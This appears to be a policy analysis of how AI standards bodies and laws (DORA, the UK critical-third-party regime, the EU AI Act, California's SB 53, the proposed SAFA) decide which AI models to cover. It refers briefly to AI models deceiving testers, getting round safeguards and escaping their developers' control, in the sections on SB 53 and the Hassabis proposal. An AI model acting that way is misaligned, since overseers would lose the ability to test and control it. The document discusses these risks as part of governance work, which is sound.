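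EU regulators published their first list of critical ICT third-party providers under DORA on 18 November 2025. It named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) notes that the list also includes data centre operators and makers of technology specifically for financial services. The designated companies' work ranges from processing transactions to supplying market information and network connections, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*. No company whose main business is AI models was on the list.

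The UK has a similar regime for what it calls critical third parties. The Treasury designates the companies, and the Bank of England and two other regulators oversee them. The first four, designated in July 2026, were the UK or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026) justifies the oversight on the grounds that many firms depend on these services, so one disruption could affect several firms or markets at once.

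The Treasury named five more critical third parties on 17 November, according to Wraight (2026), *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*. They were BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and the payments company Form3. BlackRock is best known for managing investments, but it also supplies other institutions with investment software called Aladdin, which its head of government affairs discusses in The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. Oversight applies only to the companies' services that are systemic for the financial sector.

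A standards body could limit its scope in the same way, covering the hosted model that banks use to check payments but not everything else its developer sells. The standard might also include requirements like those in the UK regime, under which designated companies must manage the risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers during major incidents. For a hosted model, a deployment standard could add a minimum notice period before the developer changes or withdraws a version.

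### Four kinds of shared AI component

The method works most easily for a model that a developer runs itself and sells through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. The developer knows who its paying customers are, and they know what they use the model for. Switching models can take much longer than changing the connection, which a programmer might do in an afternoon because many APIs are alike. The customer may have spent months adjusting its instructions to suit one model, and a hospital that uses the model to sort referrals would also have to check that a replacement doesn't miss urgent cases. The realistic switching time therefore runs until the hospital can trust the new model. A shared evaluation standard could shorten it by letting the hospital test likely replacements in advance.

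Cloud inference platforms, a layer further down, supply the computers on which models run, often for several developers at once. A company that pays two developers for two models may believe it has a backup even if both run in the same data centres. One way to avoid this is to run on several clouds at once, as Form3 told The Paypers it does to keep payments moving when one cloud has trouble. This is more expensive for a large AI model, because the spare capacity consists of scarce specialised chips. DORA's attention to subcontractors is valuable here because a committee that looked only at direct contracts would miss the shared platform.

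Open-weight models need a different analysis because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and anyone can run a copy. The copies still work if the developer goes bankrupt, so by the usual measure these models are highly substitutable, or at least hard to interrupt. However, their flaws are harder to fix. An API developer can correct the model once for all its customers, while each user of an open-weight model must learn of the flaw and replace their own copy. Some users have built the model into a product and sold it to people who don't know it is there.

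Suppose 20,000 organisations run a flawed version of an open-weight model, and each month half of those still using it replace it. After six months, 20,000 ÷ 2⁶, or about 310, still have the flaw. For such a component, the time to replace a bad copy is a better measure than the time to restore a service. A standards body could shorten replacement time by setting a common way to list which model a product contains and to send out warnings about flaws.

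Contractors that test models for several laboratories may be the least obvious case. Such a company could have 30 staff and five customers, so it would rank below a moderately successful note-taking app by number of dependants. Yet if four of the five leading developers rely on it to test for biological risk, a mistake in its method could falsely reassure all four, and an intruder in its systems might reach several unreleased models. DORA's second criterion would capture this risk because it is based on the importance of the customers. Replacing the contractor could also be slow, since few people combine knowledge of pathogens, experience of testing models and permission to see the results. A committee could reasonably write standards for how such contractors check their methods and protect their access, even if it wrote none for the models themselves.

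### Proposals to treat AI providers as critical third parties

The most direct proposal came from the UK House of Commons Treasury Committee, whose January 2026 report on AI in financial services recommended that the Treasury use its powers to designate the AI and cloud providers that the sector can't do without. The committee is made up of MPs and can only make recommendations. The Treasury designated four technology companies in July. According to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*, the committee welcomed the decision but said the government might need to consider designating specific AI firms as the use of AI grew. By late November the UK list had nine companies, none of them a specialist developer of AI models.

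The regime may still cover some AI through the cloud companies, which sell access to AI models as well as storage and computing. That depends on whether regulators consider the AI services systemic. The law also sets no limit on how many companies can be designated, although the government expects to designate few, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*.

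Evidence of dependence is also growing. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of "high-materiality" systems, roughly those that matter most to the firm using them. That is a strong reason to look more closely, but the percentage alone isn't enough to decide whether any supplier should be designated. The failure of one supplier would affect about 1.3% of all high-materiality systems if 40 suppliers shared the 53% evenly, and the full 53% if there were only one supplier.

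At its May 2026 meeting, the Basel Committee discussed how malicious use of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) could change the speed and scale of cyber incidents at banks, and agreed to keep monitoring developments. This concern is about direct harm from a capable model rather than a bank's dependence on its supplier.

### Private contracts, late evidence and models with few users

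A standards body that adopted this criterion would need facts contained in contracts to which it isn't a party. DORA's registers exist because the law requires them, and they cover only finance. A hospital doesn't have to tell a volunteer committee which model it uses to read scans, and the model's developer has commercial reasons not to disclose its customers.

The committee needs less evidence to set a standard than a supervisor needs to designate a company, because the supervisor must be able to defend the designation against the company's objections. The committee can write for a category, such as hosted models used for functions that the customer can't suspend for a day, and leave each supplier and customer to work out whether they belong to it. Surveys like the one in the UK are good enough to show that a category is worth covering. The committee could also begin with a common format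 for registers of AI suppliers, which would better inform its later decisions. But it would still be guessing about hidden dependencies, where the point of failure is a supplier's own supplier.

Dependence also becomes visible only after people have adopted something. The Basel process is slow even with excellent data. The *Bank Systemic Risk Monitor* from OFR, a research office in the US Treasury, explains that the list for the end of one year appears the following November. The capital requirements in the November 2026 list apply from January 2028. In the UK, about three years passed between the 2023 act that created the regime and the first designations. AI products can gain or lose most of their users in that time.

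A defender can answer that a system with no dependants can't cause harm through dependence, so the evidence of danger grows with the danger. The committee just has to act before the number of dependants reaches the level that worries it. If that number doubles every six months, acting at one-eighth of the worrying level gives 18 months of warning, which is enough if the standard takes a year to write. If it takes three years, the committee must act six doublings early, at 1/64 of the worrying level. A committee worried about systems with 6,400 dependent firms would then have to cover any system with 100, and a great many harmless products have 100 business customers.

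Writing standards for categories is the better answer here too. If a standard for hosted models already exists, it covers a new supplier from the day that supplier signs its first hospital, and the committee doesn't have to notice the company's growth. The method is weakest when the component is a new kind, as AI agents recently were, because no category exists for it yet.

The objection that the criterion misses dangerous models with few users is harder to answer. The unreleased model that can exploit flaws in power station software has no share of any market, so its Basel-style score would be zero. The Basel rules let supervisors add a bank that falls below the cut-off, and a standards committee could give itself the same power. But a committee that added this model would do so because of what it can do to people who don't use it, and would therefore be applying the systemic-impact criterion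 instead of the shared-infrastructure one.

Defenders of this approach can partly reply that such a model needs computers to run on and a target to attack. The cloud platform that stores its weights may be shared infrastructure, and good security there makes theft less likely. The software in the power stations may also qualify if many stations use it, although it isn't AI and would probably belong to another committee. These protections are worth having, but they would not stop an authorised user from getting the model's help with a pathogen.

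## What EU and US state laws count as systemic impact

Lawmakers in the EU and several US states have already written rules that companies can use to judge whether their own models have systemic impact. A standards body that adopted the systemic-impact criterion would need a similar rule. In Europe, it may also have to follow the EU's definition, because the AI Act relies on standards for much of its detail.

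### The definition in the AI Act

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk in Article 3(65) (European Commission, AI Act Service Desk, *Article 3*). The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach, or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning to the companies that build on a model and to their customers.

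The definition includes both routes to systemic risk, but its first condition limits them to general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities. The model that turns scanned letters into text for insurers and hospitals performs a single task and has modest capabilities, so it is excluded on both counts, however many organisations depend on it.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this definition compares models with each other, a model can fall in rank while remaining just as dangerous. For example, a model released in 2026 that can guide a novice through making a pathogen could do so equally well in 2028, even if fifty other models were more capable by then and it was no longer among the most advanced.

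Another gap is that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. So a developer that keeps its model in the laboratory, like the one whose unreleased model could exploit flaws in power station software, has a good argument that these rules don't apply.

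### Training compute and the right to contest

According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model falls into the category if "appropriate technical tools and methodologies" show that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication).

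A common rule of thumb for language models puts training compute at

6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are fragments of words. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. But the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* also counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data and to fine-tune the model before deployment. If these take another 5 × 10²⁴ operations, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

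The recital describes compute as only one of the relevant "approximations" for capability, and how well it tracks risk is a separate question. Compute is practical to use because a developer can calculate it from its own records, often before training is finished. Under Recital 112, in the copy published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, the provider should notify the AI Office, which oversees these models within the Commission, within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission must keep a public list of models with systemic risk.

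A provider can contest the presumption, but it must show from the model's capabilities that the model presents no systemic risk despite its training compute (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). For example, an inefficient training run might use 2 × 10²⁵ operations and produce a model no better than those of several years earlier.

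The developer would need test results to prove this. Without an agreed evaluation standard, it could choose tests on which its model does badly, and the Commission would have reason to doubt the results. Evaluation standards are therefore useful even before anyone has decided which models are in scope.

The European Commission can also designate models that the threshold wrongly excludes, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accepts that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk through its reach, scalability or scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through a task in steps.

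The European Commission can also change the threshold. It explained in a later set of answers that it may do so to keep singling out the most advanced models as the technology improves. Raising the threshold would keep the list short, but it would remove the presumption from older models whose risks had not changed.

### Reach among business users in Annex XIII

When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission must consider seven factors in Annex XIII. Five mainly indicate what the model can do, and two indicate how many people use it.

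| Factor | Mainly indicates |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Capability |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Capability |
| (c) Training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy | Capability |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences | Capability |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy, scalability and access to tools | Capability |
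| (f) Impact on the EU market through reach | Reach |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Reach |

For factor (f), the act presumes a high impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption is weaker than the one based on compute, which puts a model above 10²⁵ operations in the category unless its provider successfully contests the presumption. Reaching 10,000 business users meets only one factor, and the Commission still has to decide whether the model belongs in the category.

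The last two factors draw on the shared-infrastructure criterion, and they fit awkwardly with the rest of the act. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to high-impact capabilities, so reach alone shouldn't be enough for a model to qualify. But Recital 111 treats a significant market impact "due to its reach" as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. It is therefore debatable whether the Commission could designate a widely used model with mediocre capabilities.

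In *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, an external study for the Commission's research service, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025) consider it legally feasible to take a model's reach into account. They are mainly concerned about bias. A chatbot that tends to argue one side of a political question may have little effect on any one person, but a large effect on public opinion if millions use it. The model doesn't need to be especially capable to have this effect. They doubt that reach alone could cause a catastrophe, but think that risks of this kind are almost certainly materialising already.

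This is a different problem from dependence, because people can depend on an unbiased model and suffer when it stops working. Röttger and colleagues explicitly leave out the use of models in critical settings such as healthcare and finance, and define reach as the number of people who interact with a model directly. Annex XIII also counts users regardless of what they use the model for or how quickly they could replace it. A model that 12,000 businesses use to draft advertisements passes the 10,000 mark. If a country's four largest banks use another model to check payments, it has four business users, and Annex XIII has no factor like DORA's for the importance of those customers.

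Even counting users is difficult. If a company reaches a model through an API and offers it as a chatbot to 2 million people, the API provider sees only one customer. Röttger and colleagues propose that every large provider of access to a model, including the chatbot company, report its monthly users for each model, and that the enforcement authority add up the reports. They reject surveys because people rarely know which version of a model they are using, and download counts because they are a poor measure of actual use. They leave open whether the act allows the Commission to demand such reports.

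Their proposal would need a standard for how many requests in a month make a person a user, because a model's user count could differ greatly if the threshold were one request rather than fifty.

### Standards for high-risk uses and a code for general-purpose models

The AI Act also has a separate rule for AI systems based on their purpose, and Europe's standards bodies have so far worked to that rule. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes two kinds of high-risk system. One is a safety component in a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device. The other is a system for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring, education or law enforcement.

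The deciding factor is the intended purpose, which the provider sets in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, applied the same principle to safety components. A system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, so a system meant only for convenience or efficiency does not qualify.

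The EU AI Act's high-risk category doesn't depend on how widely a system is used. A tool that sorts job applications is high-risk even at a firm that hires six people a year. A fraud model shared by most of a country's banks probably isn't, because Annex III's creditworthiness entry exempts AI used to detect financial fraud. The category protects individuals from serious harm in particular settings, but it doesn't identify systemic risk.

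The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's official standards organisations, to write standards for these high-risk systems. It noted in its request that the act's requirements apply in light of a system's intended purpose. A committee can therefore specify, for instance, how to check whether a recruitment tool rejects women more often than equally qualified men. A general-purpose model has no single purpose to test against, which is probably one reason lawmakers gave such models their own chapter.

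Firms have a legal incentive to follow the resulting standards. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, firms that conform to it are presumed to meet the requirements it covers (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*). This presumption can also apply to general-purpose models. But Article 40(2) requires the Commission to request standards for all the high-risk requirements, and for general-purpose models only "as applicable" (Springlex).

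In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They missed that deadline and then an extended one in August 2025. The delay was one reason for the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk obligations. Those obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

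The first harmonised standard arrived in October 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) identifies it as EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems for providers of high-risk AI. It gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the act, which covers quality management. Providers can therefore use the standard to show that they have sound procedures, but not that their systems are accurate or robust. The other standards were still in development.

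The European Parliament reported that the European Commission had issued no standardisation request for general-purpose models by October 2026. MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* attributes the delay to a decision to test the existing code of practice first. Independent experts prepared this voluntary code with input from many interested groups. The Commission says the code has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, and the safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

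Providers can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces the rule that providers who follow neither the code nor a standard must show the Commission other adequate means of compliance. But unlike a harmonised standard, the code gives no presumption of conformity, so its legal benefit is smaller.

The code focuses on capability, even though reach can help bring a model into the category. In the third draft, the experts singled out four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Röttger and colleagues point out that all four come from frontier capabilities, and that the draft treated discrimination and risks to democracy as secondary. If the Commission designated a model for its reach, the provider would have to follow commitments written mainly for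 other risks, though Röttger and colleagues think most of them are general enough to help anyway.

Much of the code resembles a deployment standard. Its Commitment 8, for example, requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. This wording was open enough to need a separate study. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment and turns it into a checklist. A standards committee could do similar work.

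The Commission has begun to enforce the law without standards. Its powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of these requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models.

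*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups object that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. Relying on declarations affects which models are covered as well as compliance, because the provider supplies the compute figure that triggers the presumption.

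A standardisation request would not fill the gap quickly. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the Commission wants to cut the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four. At that pace, a request made in early 2027 would produce a standard in early 2031. The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute when a need is urgent or highly specialised, and the evaluation of frontier models fits that description fairly well.

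### Compute and revenue in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. A developer that trains, or starts to train, a model above that threshold is a "frontier developer". If the developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer". All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents and publish certain information when they release a new frontier model. Large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how they incorporate national and international standards.

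New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The version the legislature passed in 2025 combined compute with more than $100 million of spending on training. A young company that has spent billions from investors on a model it hasn't started to sell would have met the spending threshold for a large developer, but it doesn't meet the revenue threshold. Illinois' SB 315 also combines compute with developer revenue.

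Four invented developers, each offering its model in both the EU and California, show how the rules diverge:

| Training compute | Annual revenue | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | Presumed to have systemic risk | Not a frontier model |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $40 million | Presumed to have systemic risk | Frontier developer, lighter duties |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | $5 billion | Presumed to have systemic risk | Large frontier developer, heavier duties |
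| 5 × 10²⁴, with 20,000 EU business users | $50 billion | Only if the Commission designates it | Not a frontier model |

The second and third models could be equally dangerous. Revenue mostly indicates whether a company can afford the paperwork. It is a poor measure of reach because income from phones or advertising counts as much as income from AI. One can reasonably argue for sparing small firms, but a standards body has less need to spare them because its standards are usually voluntary.

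SB 53 is more direct than the AI Act about the harm it is meant to prevent. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a frontier model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

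That list doesn't include outages. If a model that many hospitals rely on stopped working and 60 patients died, the failure would exceed the numerical threshold but fall outside the definition. California's law therefore covers direct harm from a capable model, but not failures that spread because others depend on the model. It does cover an unreleased model that can exploit flaws in power station software, if its training compute is high enough, because developers' duties begin with training and include assessing risks from their own internal use.

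### Aiming at the harm and settling for a proxy

The best argument for the systemic-impact criterion is that it is based on the outcome people want to prevent. The interoperability and shared-infrastructure criteria cover a dangerous model only if it also connects to other systems or has others depending on it. A committee that starts from impact doesn't need to know in advance whether harm will come from an outage, a stolen model or a malicious customer. It can put a pathogen test ahead of a file format because the test could prevent more harm.

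Nobody can observe the impact of a failure that hasn't happened. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, and for rare disasters the probability is little more than a guess. Suppose experts agree that misuse of a model could kill 100,000 people, but their estimates of the yearly chance range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Expected deaths then range from 1 to 1,000 a year. A company could not tell from this range whether a law applied to it, and a court would struggle to say whether a regulator had decided correctly.

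Lawmakers therefore use measurable proxies for the risk, and the choice of proxy changes what the law covers. A compute threshold covers large training runs, a revenue threshold covers rich companies, and a user threshold covers popular products. Developers can also respond to the proxy instead of the risk, for example by stopping a training run just below the compute threshold. An impact criterion based entirely on such proxies loses much of its advantage over interoperability and shared infrastructure as criteria.

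The EU partly corrects for the threshold's errors by allowing individual decisions. Providers can contest the presumption that a harmless model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. Both corrections depend on good evidence about what the model can do. The act anticipates benchmarks and other indicators for this purpose, but Europe's standards bodies have not yet been asked to write agreed tests for general-purpose models.

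A standards body doesn't need a list of regulated companies, so it could define its scope by the type of harm. For example, it could write a method for testing whether a model gives substantial help with biological weapons. Any developer could use the method, regardless of its compute or revenue, and lawmakers could decide separately who must use it. The standards body would still have to choose which harms to test for, and it could easily miss one that nobody had thought of.

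## Standards bodies that cover only frontier models

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic spent much of 2026 planning a standards body that would cover only the most capable, or frontier, models. This is a narrow version of the systemic-impact criterion that uses a model's capability as a proxy for the harm it could do. Covering only these models keeps the list short, but it leaves out systems that matter only because people depend on them, such as a model that reads scanned letters.

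### Hassabis's benchmark thresholds

The plan grew out of *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay that Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, published on 14 July 2026. He proposed that the United States set up a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees US brokerage firms and is itself overseen by a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would probably pay most of the new body's costs. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI.

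The scope criterion works in steps:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and sets thresholds on them.
2. A model that meets the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class".
3. An organisation with such a model becomes a "Frontier Lab" and shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
4. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get round its safeguards.

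The framework could apply to frontier-class models from any country, whether open or closed. All other models would be exempt. Sharing would be voluntary at first, but once the tests had proved effective, a frontier-class model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the US market.

The plan needs one set of tests to decide which models are in scope and another to decide whether those models are safe. Hassabis doesn't specify which benchmarks would decide scope. If they measured general ability in mathematics and programming, a model with average scores but unusual skill in biology would be exempt. If they measured dangerous abilities directly, someone would have to run those tests on many models to find out which were in scope.

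Whether a model reaches the threshold also depends on the test conditions. Suppose the threshold is 70%, and a model scores 62% on its own but 81% with a web browser and several attempts. The standards body has to decide which score counts, and a developer that wants to avoid review will argue for the lower one.

Hassabis wants the body to update the thresholds as models improve and to replace benchmarks that have become too easy. If the thresholds rise with the best models, dangerous older models can drop out of scope, as under the EU's definition. If the thresholds stay fixed, more and more models will meet them, eventually including those of the startups and universities he wants to spare.

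The tests are also tied to release. A developer with no plans to release its model, like the one whose model can exploit flaws in power station software, would have nothing to submit. *A FINRA for AI* (Kahn, 2026) notes that a country could similarly build a powerful model for its own military and ignore the American rules, because it would not want to sell the model in the United States.

### Amodei's compute threshold

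Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed stricter regulation in June, modelled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

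Anthropic (2026) published a legislative framework alongside the essay, with figures for who would be covered. Write C for developing models that take more than 10²⁵ operations to train, R for earning more than $500 million a year from AI, and S for spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The obligations apply to a developer if

C and (R or S).

The compute threshold is the same as the EU's, but the financial tests improve on those in California and New York. R counts only income from AI, and S covers a well-funded company that has not started selling its model. However, a developer that trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, earns $50 million and spends $300 million on research is still exempt, whatever its model can do.

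The two proposals classify some models differently. Through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a developer can get much of the larger model's ability with far less compute. A distilled model that took 5 × 10²⁴ operations and scored well would be frontier-class under Hassabis's proposal but below Anthropic's threshold. The reverse would be true of a mediocre model that a rich company trained with 4 × 10²⁵ operations. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later.

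Anthropic's proposal deals better with unreleased models. It covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as from deploying it, and its risk reports, due every six months, would include any substantially riskier model that a developer uses only internally. The power station model would therefore be covered if its developer met the compute and financial tests.

The proposals also differ in who sets the boundary. Under Hassabis's plan, the standards body sets the thresholds. Under Anthropic's, they are written into law, and a government agency reviews them at least once a year with input from industry, academia and civil society. Legal thresholds are harder to change, which is a disadvantage in such a fast-moving field. Amodei admits that Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policies has shown how a rigid list of requirements can lead people to spend most of their effort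 on things that turn out to matter very little.

A federal regulator wouldn't make a standards body unnecessary. Anthropic's framework asks for published standards for evaluators, and somebody would have to write them.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Within a week, Kahn reported, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had endorsed Hassabis's idea, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both called it "thoughtful". David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump who generally opposes technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. According to a Bloomberg report that Kahn cites, the administration was considering such a body under the SEC, the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them.

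The government's part in the plan then stalled. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Both accounts could be true. 李 also reports that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry before the government got more involved.

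OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the companies now planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027.

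SAFA would have four main functions, as 李 describes them:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how laboratories should carry out the safety promises they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some of this testing, but some members thought it lacked the resources to do enough. Stan adds that the plan did not yet specify any enforcement powers.

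SAFA would also decide which models need assessment, by setting its own standards and benchmarks. People in the industry already disagree about this. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models would probably be outside the first round, though they could be included later if their models reached the threshold. Some fear that SAFA could become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers in particular would struggle to help write the standards.

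SAFA has published no capability threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether it based the first round on test scores or on who joined the working group. Leaving Meta out could be fair if its models are less capable than those of the three founders, since a capability threshold should then exclude them.

The exclusion is harder to defend for the best open-weight models. In July 2026 Kahn described Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, as almost equal to the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so testing before release is even more important for an open model than for an equally capable closed one.

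By early December, no established news outlet appears to have reported SAFA's launch. Hassabis stepped down from running Google's AI work in August but remained chair of Google DeepMind and still wanted international standards, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

Companies and governments had meanwhile made other commitments, each with different members. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. If SAFA starts in 2027, they will have to choose auditors before it has accredited any.

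In November, OpenAI and Anthropic also joined six governments and other developers in signing a declaration that includes a promise to develop and follow common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

SAFA's definition of "frontier" could matter well beyond its members. The Australian government announced on 10 November that it would legislate for frontier AI companies. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government described frontier AI as the most sophisticated models at the edge of current capability but gave no thresholds. A government that hasn't set thresholds might well adopt a definition that the industry already uses. In the United States, several bills in Congress would require independent audits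 or testing before release, but Tam, in *United States*, noted in late November that none had become law.

### Project INCITS 594

The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), a more traditional standards body accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), is also working on frontier models. ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) announced the INCITS 594 project, a "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI".

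ANSI describes the framework's subject as "the most advanced general-purpose AI systems", whose growing capabilities may create distinct risks to public safety and security, such as advanced cybersecurity and biological threats. The description sets no threshold for compute, revenue or test scores. The framework is meant to cover the full risk management lifecycle, so it would probably look more like a deployment standard than a test.

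A vague scope does less damage in a voluntary framework than in a law, because a developer that isn't sure whether it is covered can follow the framework anyway. But the phrase "most advanced" won't much help an insurer or a court later determine whether a developer should have followed the framework.

In June 2026 the work was at an early stage. INCITS was inviting people from industry, government, academia and civil society to take part, and the project's full number still ended in "202x" instead of a year. ANSI named no sponsor, but it quoted Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, in support of the project. He was due to moderate a public session on it in July with experts from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum, so SAFA's planners are connected to this project too. Unlike SAFA,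 INCITS has invited outsiders to help write the text from the start.

### Few models and scarce testers

The best argument for covering only frontier models is that a small number of them carry most of the catastrophic risk, because dangerous abilities, such as writing working attack software, tend to appear first in the most capable models. Amodei cites Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's own models, as the clearest evidence so far that frontier models can threaten banks and critical infrastructure. These models are also very expensive to train, so a standards body can deal with a few large companies instead of thousands of small ones.

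Skilled testers are scarce, which is a reason for a standards body to cover few models. Suppose a body has 40 specialists who each work 220 days a year, or 8,800 days in total. If a thorough examination takes 200 days of specialist work, the body can examine 44 models a year. If it had to examine 2,000 models, each would get 4.4 days. That isn't enough to find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and the specialists would spend nearly all of their time on models that obviously can't.

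The exemption also protects small developers. A company with six employees can't spare three of them to write risk reports, and a university group might abandon a useful model if it had to pay for an audit. Amodei says Anthropic held back from proposing binding rules in 2023 and 2024 partly because early legislation could have created pointless work while missing the real risks. A narrow scope limits the harm from such mistakes.

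This argument comes mostly from the companies that would be covered. That doesn't make it wrong, and the duties they are asking for would fall on themselves, at least at first. But the argument is about direct harm, and it gives no reason to think that the most capable models are also the ones whose failure would spread furthest through the people and systems that depend on them.

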